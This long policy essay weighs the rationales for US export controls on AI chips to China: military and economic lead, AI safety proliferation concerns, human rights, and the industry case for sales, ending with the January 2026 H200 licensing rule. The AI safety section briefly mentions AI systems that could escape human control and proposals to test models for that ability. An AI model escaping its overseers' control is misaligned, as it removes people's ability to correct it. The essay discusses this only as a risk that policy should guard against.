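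SCSP explains its urgency by comparing China with the Soviet Union, whose economy never exceeded about a third of the American one. China's was about three-quarters as large in 2021. The United States outspent the Soviet Union for decades, but it cannot expect to do the same with a rival nearly its own size. SCSP also worries about dependence, writing that Chinese companies already dominated the markets for drones, high-capacity batteries, permanent magnets and solar panels, and that a shortage of chips had cost the United States about 1 per cent of its output in 2021.

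Yet export controls are a small part of what SCSP recommends. They appear in the last section of a five-part strategy, alongside investment screening and plans for sanctions in a military crisis. The other four parts cover matters such as stockpiling minerals, building 5G networks, training workers and keeping the dollar dominant. SCSP thought American productivity growth had slowed since 2004 partly because new technologies had not yet spread through the economy, and refusing to sell accelerators to China does nothing to spread them through the American economy. Controls help only in relative terms, by slowing Chinese growth, so they make much more sense if the United States judges its power by the gap between the two countries than if it judges by how well its own economy is doing.

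### Making chips at home

Raimondo cared more about where companies make chips. In a speech at Georgetown University in February 2023, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she argued that a country that stops manufacturing eventually stops inventing. In the 1960s, she said, American engineers learned how to improve chips by producing millions of them and making small changes every day. American companies later moved the factories abroad, believing they could keep their lead without them. By 2023 Taiwan was making 92 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, and the United States had lost a third of its semiconductor manufacturing jobs in twenty years.

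She also described how dependence had hurt ordinary companies. In 2022, Ford could not get enough chips for parts as simple as windscreen wipers, and its workers in places like Michigan and Indiana had only three full weeks of work all year. Her answer was the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave her department 39 billion dollars to subsidise factories and 11 billion for research. She wanted the United States to have at least two large new clusters of leading-edge logic factories by 2030. The Commerce Department later set a target for the country to make 20 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by the end of the decade.

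This is a case for subsidies, and export controls can help only by holding back foreign competitors. Raimondo said at Georgetown that China had built more than 80 per cent of the world's new capacity for certain older chips in the previous two years. A government that wanted to protect American makers of those chips would restrict the older machines that Chinese factories use, which the military argument mostly doesn't cover. Raimondo didn't propose that in either speech. She said the United States was not aiming for self-sufficiency, and at MIT she rejected decoupling, pointing out that exports to China supported 750,000 American jobs. Her department was helping small American firms sell personal care products there.

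Protecting American production is also different from protecting American companies' sales, which the chip controls have often hurt. Soon after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed three new AI products for China. *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reports that Commerce Secretary Raimondo told a defence conference that December that the United States would deny China its most advanced chips and that her department needed more money to do it. *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* (Fierce Sensors) reports that she acknowledged some chip executives in the audience were "a little cranky" about their lost revenue, and added, "Such is life." Her remarks suggest that protecting Nvidia's market share was not her main aim.

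### Separation as the goal

Oren Cass, then executive director of the conservative think tank American Compass, thought that Sullivan and Yellen had both asked for too little. In his response for Brookings, he wrote that reducing particular dependencies was not enough and that the United States had to separate its economy from China's. Even if China disarmed tomorrow and credibly gave up all its ambitions abroad, he argued, trade with it would still do deep harm. American companies and workers would have to compete with Chinese companies that the state owns, controls or subsidises, so officials in Beijing would influence where Americans invest and what jobs they can find.

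Cass also argued on political grounds that a company seeking the largest profit will avoid offending the Chinese Communist Party if most of that profit is in China. His example was Michael Bloomberg, who apologised after Boris Johnson criticised China at Bloomberg's conference. He added that nobody had seriously considered joining the American and Soviet economies, and that the United States had accepted such ties with China only because it wrongly expected trade to make China more liberal.

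None of these reasons is military, and they apply to trade in furniture as much as trade in accelerators. They also concern imports and the influence that comes with Chinese profits more than they concern exports. They therefore don't lead directly to a ban on selling chips, which would not stop subsidised Chinese goods from reaching American shops.

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) draws on history to argue for chip controls. It says that for 25 years Western companies entered China hoping for lasting profits, handed over technology, and then lost their lead to local firms that the government favoured. It lists solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications among the industries lost, and calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The paper also makes a long military argument,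 but it says that selling the chips would, at best, speed up China's economic progress and make it more competitive with the United States. American Compass considers even that outcome harmful, whereas Yellen had said that the United States did not seek to hold back China's modernisation.

### Signs of a broad motive

Officials rarely announce an economic motive for a security measure, so we have to infer it from what the measure covers and how officials judge it. A broad motive is more likely if the controls reach older chips and industries with no military importance, if officials measure success by the market share of China's companies, or if reliable proof that a buyer is civilian would make no difference. The table shows what we would expect to see under each aim.

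| Aim | Older chips and civilian industries | Measure of success | Would proof of civilian use matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Mostly open to trade, unless weapons need the product and substitutes are scarce | What China's armed forces can do | Yes, if officials could rely on it |
| General technology lead | Older chips mostly open, new civilian technologies restricted | The gap in capability | No |
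| Domestic production | Restricted where Chinese companies compete with American ones | Shares of world production and sales | No |
| Decoupling | Restricted | How little the two economies depend on each other | No |

The October 2022 rule looks narrow on older chips. American Compass wants broader restrictions, and sees a gap in the lack of country-wide US controls on equipment for making chips of any kind, advanced or not. But a government could have military as well as economic reasons to restrict older chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the news site Domino Theory that many less advanced chips take very specific knowledge to make, and that armed forces use some of them in sensors and communications. Controls on chips for car windows would be better evidence of an economic motive than controls on radar chips of the same age.

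The same department runs the subsidies and the export controls, so their aims are easy to confuse. The 20 per cent market-share target belongs to the subsidies, and it would be wrong to cite it as the purpose of the export controls. In 2024 Sullivan said that China was producing far more electric cars, solar cells and batteries than it needed and driving foreign manufacturers out of business, and he defended American tariffs as a response. This is a concern about market share, but the tool used to address it was tariffs, so the export controls could still have a narrower purpose.

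Sales for civilian use are in principle the clearest test of whether someone fears only the Chinese army or wants the largest possible technology lead, but this test is also the hardest to apply. If a chain of Chinese hospitals let inspectors monitor its accelerators constantly, and the inspectors could show that the chips only analysed scans, someone who feared only the army would approve the sale. Someone who wanted the largest possible lead would still refuse, because China would gain better hospitals and medical software. In practice no one can offer such proof, and BIS has said that military-civil fusion makes civilian claims hard to trust, so a refusal by BIS fits either motive. American Compass is clearer about its motive. It calls the distinction between civilian and military use "effectively meaningless" and objects to China's civilian gains as well.

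The Trump administration reviews applications for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, but it also takes a 25 per cent tariff on each chip. Its willingness to license sales may therefore reflect the money as much as any confidence in the buyers, so the policy is not clear evidence that civilian use matters.

### The industrial-policy objection

That tariff is one of the main pieces of evidence for critics who say the controls have become industrial policy, meaning government efforts to steer particular industries. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that the controls began as a response to narrow security concerns and that officials have since used them to raise revenue, pursue industrial aims and bargain in trade talks. Nvidia's H200s pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the US government can collect the tariff. Howell's complaint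 about revenue is hard to answer on security grounds, since a 25 per cent tariff doesn't make a chip any less useful to a weapons laboratory.

His other example is the argument by some analysts for tighter limits on H200 exports, on the grounds that Nvidia could use the factory capacity to make better chips for American customers. A bill in Congress called the GAIN AI Act rests on a similar idea. Howell replies that Nvidia cannot simply switch production from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips, because the two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. He also objects that officials would be directing a private company's production, much as American regulators set prices in transport and telecommunications until the government began abandoning the practice in the 1970s. The comparison is loose, because refusing certain foreign customers is a much smaller intrusion than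 setting prices for a whole industry, but it fits better when the refusal is meant to move goods to domestic buyers.

The critics also expect a broad policy to provoke more retaliation. Triolo blames the controls for China's decision on 4 April 2025 to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets made with them. American missile guidance systems contain such magnets, and he expects replacing the Chinese supply to take years. He says China is now building its own version of the American system, with limits on end uses and rules that apply in third countries.

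The timing weakens part of this charge. Beijing acted two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, and Sullivan also blamed the tariffs when he spoke to Schneider. Triolo answers that China had been preparing its licensing regime since 2022. Both may be right, since Beijing could have built the system because of the chip controls and then used it in response to the tariffs.

Seeking the widest possible lead also strains relations with allies. Ryan Hass wrote in the Brookings collection that virtually no other country sees China as the threat that Washington does. He thought partners would be more easily persuaded to support a policy meant to change China's behaviour than one meant to constrain its growth. His colleague Mireya Solís said that export controls that apply to companies outside the United States still irritated allies, as did subsidies that favoured American production.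 A speech about the largest possible American lead feeds the suspicion, which Yellen had tried to answer, that the controls serve American companies.

Chorzempa, in the same collection, described how a broad policy could undermine itself. Foreign manufacturers that fear future controls may remove American parts from their products so that Washington has no hold over them. American companies then lose sales, and the government loses the leverage that made the controls work. The more products officials might restrict, the more manufacturers have reason to do this.

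Defenders of a broad lead reply that economic and military power cannot be separated, so it does not matter whether the policy is also industrial policy. Domino Theory made this argument in 2023 after comparing American officials' reasons for their chip policies. A new factory in Arizona provides jobs, makes the chip supply safer and helps keep weapons ahead of China's, and the site concluded that there were "no real divides" between these aims. Miller argued more specifically that Chinese subsidies that expand China's chip industry and shrink the Western one affect security, even if Beijing's motive is commercial, because the armed forces of both sides draw on the same industries.

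Miller's point is sound for chips, where an industry that loses its factories also loses engineers and suppliers that defence companies need. But the general reply is too broad, because it would also justify restricting soya beans. Defenders have to show that chips add to military power more quickly or more surely than other goods do, which brings them back to something like the tests of the narrow case. A weapons laboratory can be using an accelerator within weeks of delivery, whereas the extra tax revenue from a more productive Chinese clothing industry takes years to build up and adds to military power only if Beijing spends it on weapons.

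The reply is also a better argument for building factories at home than for refusing to sell abroad. If economic strength is the foundation of military strength, a measure that reduces American chip companies' revenue does some military harm as well as good. Triolo says that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rule. Without one, officials who wanted the largest possible lead could not know whether a particular control would widen or narrow it.

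## The AI safety and human rights cases

Some supporters of chip controls care less about which country leads in AI than about what the most capable systems could do in anyone's hands. They fear that a terrorist might use one to design a biological weapon, or that a developer might lose control of one that acts on its own. Researchers who work on these dangers call their field AI safety. Many of them give a proliferation rationale for chip controls, which is that restricting advanced chips, much like restricting enriched uranium, limits how many people can make something that could kill millions.

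Human rights advocates want to stop companies from supplying governments that use AI to watch and detain their own citizens. They and AI safety advocates both support controls on some sales to China, but they favor different rules because their reasons differ.

### From chips to catastrophe

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that chips would decide who could build the most powerful AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He wrote that the controls were not a way to avoid competition with China, but his company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from their shortage of chips.

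Amodei began with scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve fairly smoothly as developers train them with more computing power. As an illustration, he supposed that a model costing 1 million dollars to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a 10 million dollar model 40 per cent, and a 100 million dollar model 60 per cent. Engineers keep finding cheaper methods, but companies spend the savings on training better models. He therefore expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

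Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing as training GPT-2, and that another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Training at that scale would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of the largest nuclear power plants. Since few organisations could afford this, he thought governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He warned that his proposals would be much less attractive if scaling stopped working, if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

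DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model close to the best American ones and reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about 1 billion dollars. Amodei thought smugglers had probably supplied some of them. He did not count this as a failure, because he believed the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. Smuggling a million chips would mean hiding tens of billions of dollars in trade, which is much harder.

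Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer who loses access to new ones soon falls behind. Belfield thought reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register of who owns the best chips. He estimated that they make up less than 1 per cent of the chips made with the most advanced processes and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so he called his proposal a high fence around a very small yard. Amodei likewise saw no reason to stop selling games consoles to China.

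If only a few companies can train the most capable models, governments have fewer developers to inspect, and fewer people can cause a disaster through malice or carelessness. But this applies only to the newest models. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that costs 1 billion dollars to train today would cost about 16 million in three years, and a company under export controls could probably find enough chips to train it. Controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it. The delay helps only if others use it to prepare, for example by repairing software flaws or improving defences against disease. It ends at once if a thief steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or the developer publishes them.

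A delay could also give the leading country time to be careful. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, neither would dare to pause, and American opponents of AI regulation would be right to say that China would jump ahead. He expected that the United States would need both to speed up and to hold China back to keep its lead, but pointed out that speeding up leaves less time for care. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want a longer American lead to allow more time to manage risks, and add that it would strengthen the American position in negotiations.

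Export controls do not ensure that the leader will use the extra time well. American companies also race one another, and keeping chips from China does not slow that race. In another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, Amodei asked the leading companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports that he wanted each company to admit permanent outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. His request suggests that the American lead had not made the companies cautious.

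### What the argument requires besides controls on China

If the danger comes from the technology, the argument applies to every country and company that could build it. Belfield worried that some state might set itself up as a "compute haven", like a tax haven, where companies could train models without supervision. He mentioned the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that did not yet have effective rules. Amodei, himself the chief executive of an AI company, thinks American companies are a danger too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

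The proliferation rationale therefore requires limits at home. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research in ways that make the other dangers worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Belfield would have regulators assess large training projects before they start, and possibly refuse chips to American companies that do not cooperate. Someone who only wanted to stay ahead of China would have little reason to accept such rules, since they slow American companies.

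People who support the controls for AI safety reasons should also be willing to lift them for countries that prove they are developing AI safely. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. A new international agency would set safety rules for AI and check that governments enforced them. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that passed, and a country that failed could qualify later.

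The agreement would rely on knowing where the chips are. Each chip would have a unique number in a shared register, and auditors would visit some owners at random. Later chips could help verify their own location. An inspector's computer would send the chip a coded message and time the reply, which would take longer if the chip had moved far from its registered address.

Belfield lists several objections to his proposed agreement. Countries outside it would have a reason to smuggle chips or make their own, and many would resent a system that allows the technology to some countries and denies it to others. China might see the agreement as another hostile act. He replies that the existing controls already encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, and that they cut China off with no way back, whereas his agreement would give it one.

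His proposal helps distinguish the proliferation rationale from the case for the largest possible lead. If China accepted inspectors who could reliably show that no Chinese company was training a dangerous model, a supporter of the proliferation rationale should be willing to sell China chips, but a supporter of the largest possible lead should still refuse, as in the example of the inspected hospitals.

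Amodei's position combines parts of both. In June 2026 he proposed that democracies share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and admit any country that met the group's standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. Ideally, he wrote, the whole world would join. But in 2025 he had hoped for a "unipolar world", in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models, at least for a time. He said his aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance and that everyone should share the benefits of AI in science and medicine. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026) reports that his September essay called for a lead "as large as possible", nearly the wording Sullivan used in 2022. In late 2024 he had written that isolated adversaries might one day "give up competing with democracies" in return for the benefits of AI, a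 much larger concession than accepting safety inspections.

Anthropic sometimes makes the case for controls without mentioning proliferation. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that AI companies had a responsibility to put American national security first. He called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important factor within governments' control in whether the Chinese Communist Party closed the gap. Belfield would like a US-led partnership of allies to train the most advanced models, and considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

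Some other safety researchers have proposed an international agreement to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. They accept that this would end the US lead. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. The export controls could then serve as a bargaining chip, but only if the United States is willing to give them up.

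### Disagreements among safety advocates

Some people who share these fears think the controls make the race more dangerous. In mid-2025, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in The Cairo Review, a policy journal of the American University in Cairo, recalled that Amodei himself had warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". If officials believe the first country to build human-level AI will dominate the others, each side will fear falling behind. According to the essay, either might then attack the other's data centres, or Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American companies depend on. This is a guess about how leaders would behave under pressure, but such a war would be terrible even if it is unlikely.

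Amodei replied in the ChinaTalk interview that the most dangerous race is an even one, in which neither side can risk slowing down. He thinks a chip shortage limits what the country that is behind can do, while his critics think fear makes it try harder and take more risks. Both could be true, since a Chinese company might build weaker models and also spend less time testing them.

The disagreement also depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. After the October 2022 rule, some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, pointed out that China might accept safety standards to keep its access to American chips, and that the United States would lose this influence once China made its own. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest and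 called anything later "almost irrelevant". Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has more reason to preserve American influence now. Like Amodei, the Cairo Review essay predicts human-level AI soon, but it reaches the opposite conclusion about the controls because some of their supporters admit that a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear.

Another dispute is about cooperation with Chinese researchers. Zilan Qian argued in a post that advocates should not call export controls "AI safety". She described American researchers who presented their work on the controls to Chinese people, or assumed that Chinese people supported it. A supporter of the controls replied in *Export Controls Are AI Safety* and agreed that this was foolish. Everyone may be safer if fewer people hold dangerous technology, but a Chinese researcher has no reason to agree that those few should be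 American.

The same supporter acknowledged that safety advocates have allies with different motives. Some people back the controls because they see China as an enemy or an unethical state, and others because they want to protect American business, while safety researchers mainly want to prevent a catastrophe. The supporter claimed to be somewhere in the middle, and hoped the controls would also hinder mass surveillance.

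The supporter argued that the controls don't ruin cooperation because different people work on the two. The US government and the research organisation RAND work on the controls, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia, which works on AI safety in China, talk to Chinese counterparts. Some of these efforts succeeded while the controls were in force, and Chinese companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters. The supporter compared the policy to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while helping other countries with reactor safety.

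The supporter conceded that the controls hampered cooperation more than necessary, because it was not clear that the Chinese models of the time were dangerous. The suggested compromise was to ban chip sales but let Chinese companies rent computing power, with checks for dangerous uses. This suits the proliferation rationale, because the owner of a data centre can watch for such uses and cut off the customer. Amodei also worried less about rented chips in 2025 for that reason, although he wanted the practice to stop eventually at large scale. By September 2026 he was asking Washington to crack down on large-scale rental, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). BIS chose to restrict rental with its remote access rule that November.

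China's reaction to that essay gives Qian's side some support. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But the controls did not end official contact. Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance ten days later, and Washington announced an AI dialogue with Beijing after they met.

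It is hard to tell how much the controls have reduced cooperation between the United States and China. Amodei had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an earlier American delegation tried to discuss AI safety. They may not have cared about the subject, or they may have seen no reason to help a government that was restricting their access to chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a convincing demonstration of danger would do more than anything else to bring the two countries together, and that researchers who wanted a pause should make finding such a demonstration their main task.

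Safety advocates also risk helping allies who will not help them in return. Trump has kept the ban on the most advanced chips, but he called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In June 2026 Amodei's proposed mandatory tests had still not been adopted, while the chip controls had been in force for almost four years. Washington had adopted the part of his programme that security officials also wanted. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to another of his essays, shows the same frustration among more worried safety advocates. It agrees with him about export controls but criticises him for not calling for more demanding measures.

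Amodei responds that a lead removes the best argument against regulation, which is that China would win if American companies slowed down. But he has to convince politicians that the lead is large enough for those companies to slow down. If politicians want the largest lead possible, they will always have a reason to delay regulation.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, a group of democracies cannot govern it alone. This problem would remain even if the United States regulated its own companies. The paper recommends a United Nations process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the testing standards. This process would have broader support than Amodei's coalition but would probably be much slower, and he expects the danger within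 a few years.

### The charge that longtermists started a new cold war

Some critics blame the AI safety movement for the export controls. By 2023, writers on the American left were accusing longtermists of escalating tension with China. Longtermists believe that protecting people who will live far in the future should be a main priority, and many work on AI because they think it could end humanity.

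According to the Cairo Review essay, Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, was a major donor to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had reviewed Chinese military contracts for AI chips. Several former CSET staff then worked on AI policy and export controls in the White House and the Commerce Department, where they heavily influenced Sullivan. The essay also says that safety researchers had popularised the idea of controlling AI through computing power, at first to stop anyone from misusing it, and that officials then used the idea against China.

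Some effective altruists agreed with critics that CSET had contributed to the October 2022 rule and that worse relations with China were a real drawback, but disputed that the rule had wrecked world supply chains. They also objected when critics counted Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as a longtermist, because he seemed to want the United States to develop AI before its competitors.

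The connections are real, but they do not show that fear of an AI catastrophe caused the policy. The rule's stated reasons were weapons, military planning and surveillance. Before Biden's officials took office, the Trump administration had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. It seems more likely that longtermist money helped train people who knew where the chokepoints were, and that officials used this knowledge for aims they already had. It is still fair to ask whether donors who wanted to prevent a race expected that.

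### Xinjiang and the 2019 listings

On 7 October 2019, exactly three years before the first chip rule, BIS announced it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List for their part in repression in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Chinese authorities there had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims and watched the rest with a dense system of cameras, checkpoints and databases. Twenty of the organisations were police bodies, and the other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. American suppliers needed a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS said it would normally refuse one.

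Even an ordinary server needed a licence if it was going to one of these 28 buyers, while a hospital in Shanghai could buy from American companies as before.

The reasons for the listings also do not depend on any threat to Americans. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* points out that Amodei names the Chinese people as the most likely victims of the Communist Party's AI, and argues that repression inside a country does not make that country a danger to others. This is a good reply to someone who cites Xinjiang as evidence of a military threat, but it doesn't answer someone who wants to protect Uyghurs.

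The human rights rationale applies worldwide, since a camera system that helps police round up a minority is equally objectionable in any country. The United States has sometimes applied it to companies in friendly countries. In November 2021, BIS put NSO Group, a company from Israel, a close American partner, on the Entity List because it had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists and activists. A consistent policy would also limit American police and intelligence agencies, as Amodei's proposal to stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk would do.

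Entity List controls can miss companies related to the buyers they name. SenseTime told investors in 2021 that the restrictions applied only to its Beijing subsidiary. Chinese companies also make most of the equipment that the police need, including the cameras, so cutting off American parts may not protect anyone in Xinjiang. Some advocates would still want the listings, because they believe American companies should not take part in such abuses even if others will.

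Performance thresholds serve this aim poorly because surveillance does not need the best chips. The *New York Times* reported in 2020 that a computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang, used Intel and Nvidia chips to process surveillance footage. The V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time of the 2019 listings, scores about 2,000 points of total processing performance, well below the 4,800 limit BIS set in 2023. A police force could therefore have built its system entirely from chips that the later rules left uncontrolled, while those rules stopped a Chinese cancer laboratory from buying an H100.

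Newer AI might make large numbers of chips more useful to the police. Cameras can recognise faces with modest hardware, but language models could also read everyone's messages for signs of dissent. If one accelerator could read 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, the police would need about 16,000 accelerators to process 10,000 tokens a day for each of 1.4 billion people. The real number could be several times higher or lower, but this estimate is below the 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had, and Amodei said the controls were never meant to stop purchases of that size. Limits strict enough to keep a million chips out of China could still leave the police enough to monitor messages this way.

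## The case for selling chips to China

Most of the groups described so far, despite their different reasons for restricting chips, assume that a ban leaves China weaker than sales would. American chip companies and their allies in Washington disagree. They argue that a ban gives Huawei a large home market without its strongest competitor, while selling China somewhat weaker chips better preserves American revenue and China's dependence on American chips.

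Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was the most vocal advocate of selling chips to China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had a lot of money at stake, as Huang had estimated the Chinese market for its data-centre chips at about 50 billion dollars a year, according to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 earnings call.

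### Revenue, scale and software

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, set out a fuller version of this case in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*. The argument starts from the high fixed cost of making chips. Suppose Nvidia and Huawei each spend $5 billion designing an accelerator, Nvidia sells 4 million outside China, and Chinese buyers want another million. If Nvidia can sell to them, it spreads its design cost over 5 million chips, or $1,000 each, and Huawei may never earn back its $5 billion. If Washington bans the sales, Nvidia's design cost per chip rises to $1,250. Huawei gets those million sales because the buyers have no other supplier, and the revenue pays for its next design. In time, Huawei could also compete with Nvidia abroad.

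Software adds to the effect because most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a system with years of accumulated tools and fixes. A developer who moves to a Huawei chip has to rewrite code and work around faults that nobody has fixed yet. Each switch makes the next one easier, so a ban forces the whole Chinese industry to improve Huawei's software together. Few Chinese engineers have a reason to switch if they can buy Nvidia's chips.

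Officials in the second Trump administration extended the argument to the rest of the world. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote in September 2025 that American companies must be able to sell "the American technology stack" (chips and the models and applications that run on them) abroad, with security requirements. Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025) reports that he thought the United States would otherwise forfeit the AI race. He feared that developing countries would buy Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models as a package if American products were harder to get. His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that "winning the AI race = market share".

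The argument also appeals to people who favour free markets, who think a sale that both sides want should go ahead unless the government can show that it does enough harm to others. Companies also need stable rules because they plan chips years ahead. ITIF complains that the administration banned exports of chip design software in May 2025 and lifted the ban in July.

ITIF thinks chip sales can delay China's progress, though it does not expect them to keep China dependent forever. It wants to preserve the American lead in chips for security and commercial reasons. The officials who imposed the controls have a similar aim, but ITIF expects a ban to work against it.

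### A smaller yard

ITIF also calls for "reviving" the small yard and high fence. It says the Biden administration went wrong by repeatedly restricting more chips and then adding more rules to stop evasion. ITIF would bar American companies from selling anything to organisations on the Entity List or on a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. Other Chinese buyers would have to wait a fixed period, such as six or twelve months, before ordering a newly released chip.

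A fixed wait before chips could be sold to China would restrict far fewer of them than Trump's controls do. Nvidia releases new generations of accelerators one or two years apart, and its Blackwell chips were already on the market in 2025. Even with a twelve-month wait, Chinese companies could have bought Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, but the Trump administration refused to allow the sales. A fixed wait would also save Nvidia from designing weaker chips for China each time the limits changed.

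The plan depends heavily on the lists. Gregory Allen's objection to the pre-2022 rules, that resellers inside China were passing chips to military buyers American companies refused to supply, applies here too. ITIF suggests a longer list if the present ones miss organisations that support the army. It would also require Chinese buyers, as a condition of a licence, to switch on voluntary software that confirms where their chips are. It opposes making such features compulsory, because foreign customers might fear Washington could use them to disable the chips, and Beijing could call them back doors.

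### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to run AI models while complying with earlier export limits. Krishnan, who usually favoured exports, said there was still "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to such chips inside China. The administration changed its mind in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sale by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

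In August the administration said it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds from Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to approved Chinese buyers. ITIF says that licences came only after Nvidia had agreed to pay, while Fortune (2025) dates the first ones to July. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said later in August that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. In another report, Fortune (2025) quoted her as saying Nvidia might sell 5 billion dollars' worth of H20s in the next quarter. It sold about 50 million dollars' worth, a shortfall that VectorShift's summary of the earnings call attributes to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

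On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a far larger concession, since the H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the TPP scale that US rules use. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the H200 about 32 per cent ahead of Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip, in processing power, and 50 per cent ahead in how fast it reads from memory.

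The government's share rose to 25 per cent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which makes a charge on outgoing chips legally risky, so the administration now collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States from Taiwan. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff applies to chips within the same performance limits as the export rule.

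Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. These reasons would apply equally to other manufactured exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, came closer to Huang's argument when he said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

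### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into legal effect on 15 January, moving applications for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it was already on sale in the United States. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, and AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, is just under the TPP limit.

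An exporter that wants the easier review has to meet further conditions:

- **Supply.** Exports must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The processing power that a company sends to China and Macau in a given product can be at most half of what it has shipped to users in the United States in the same product since launch.
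- **Buyers.** The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, or to anyone on the Entity List, and such users must not have remote access to them. The exporter must list expected remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check a sample of each shipment inside the United States before it leaves.

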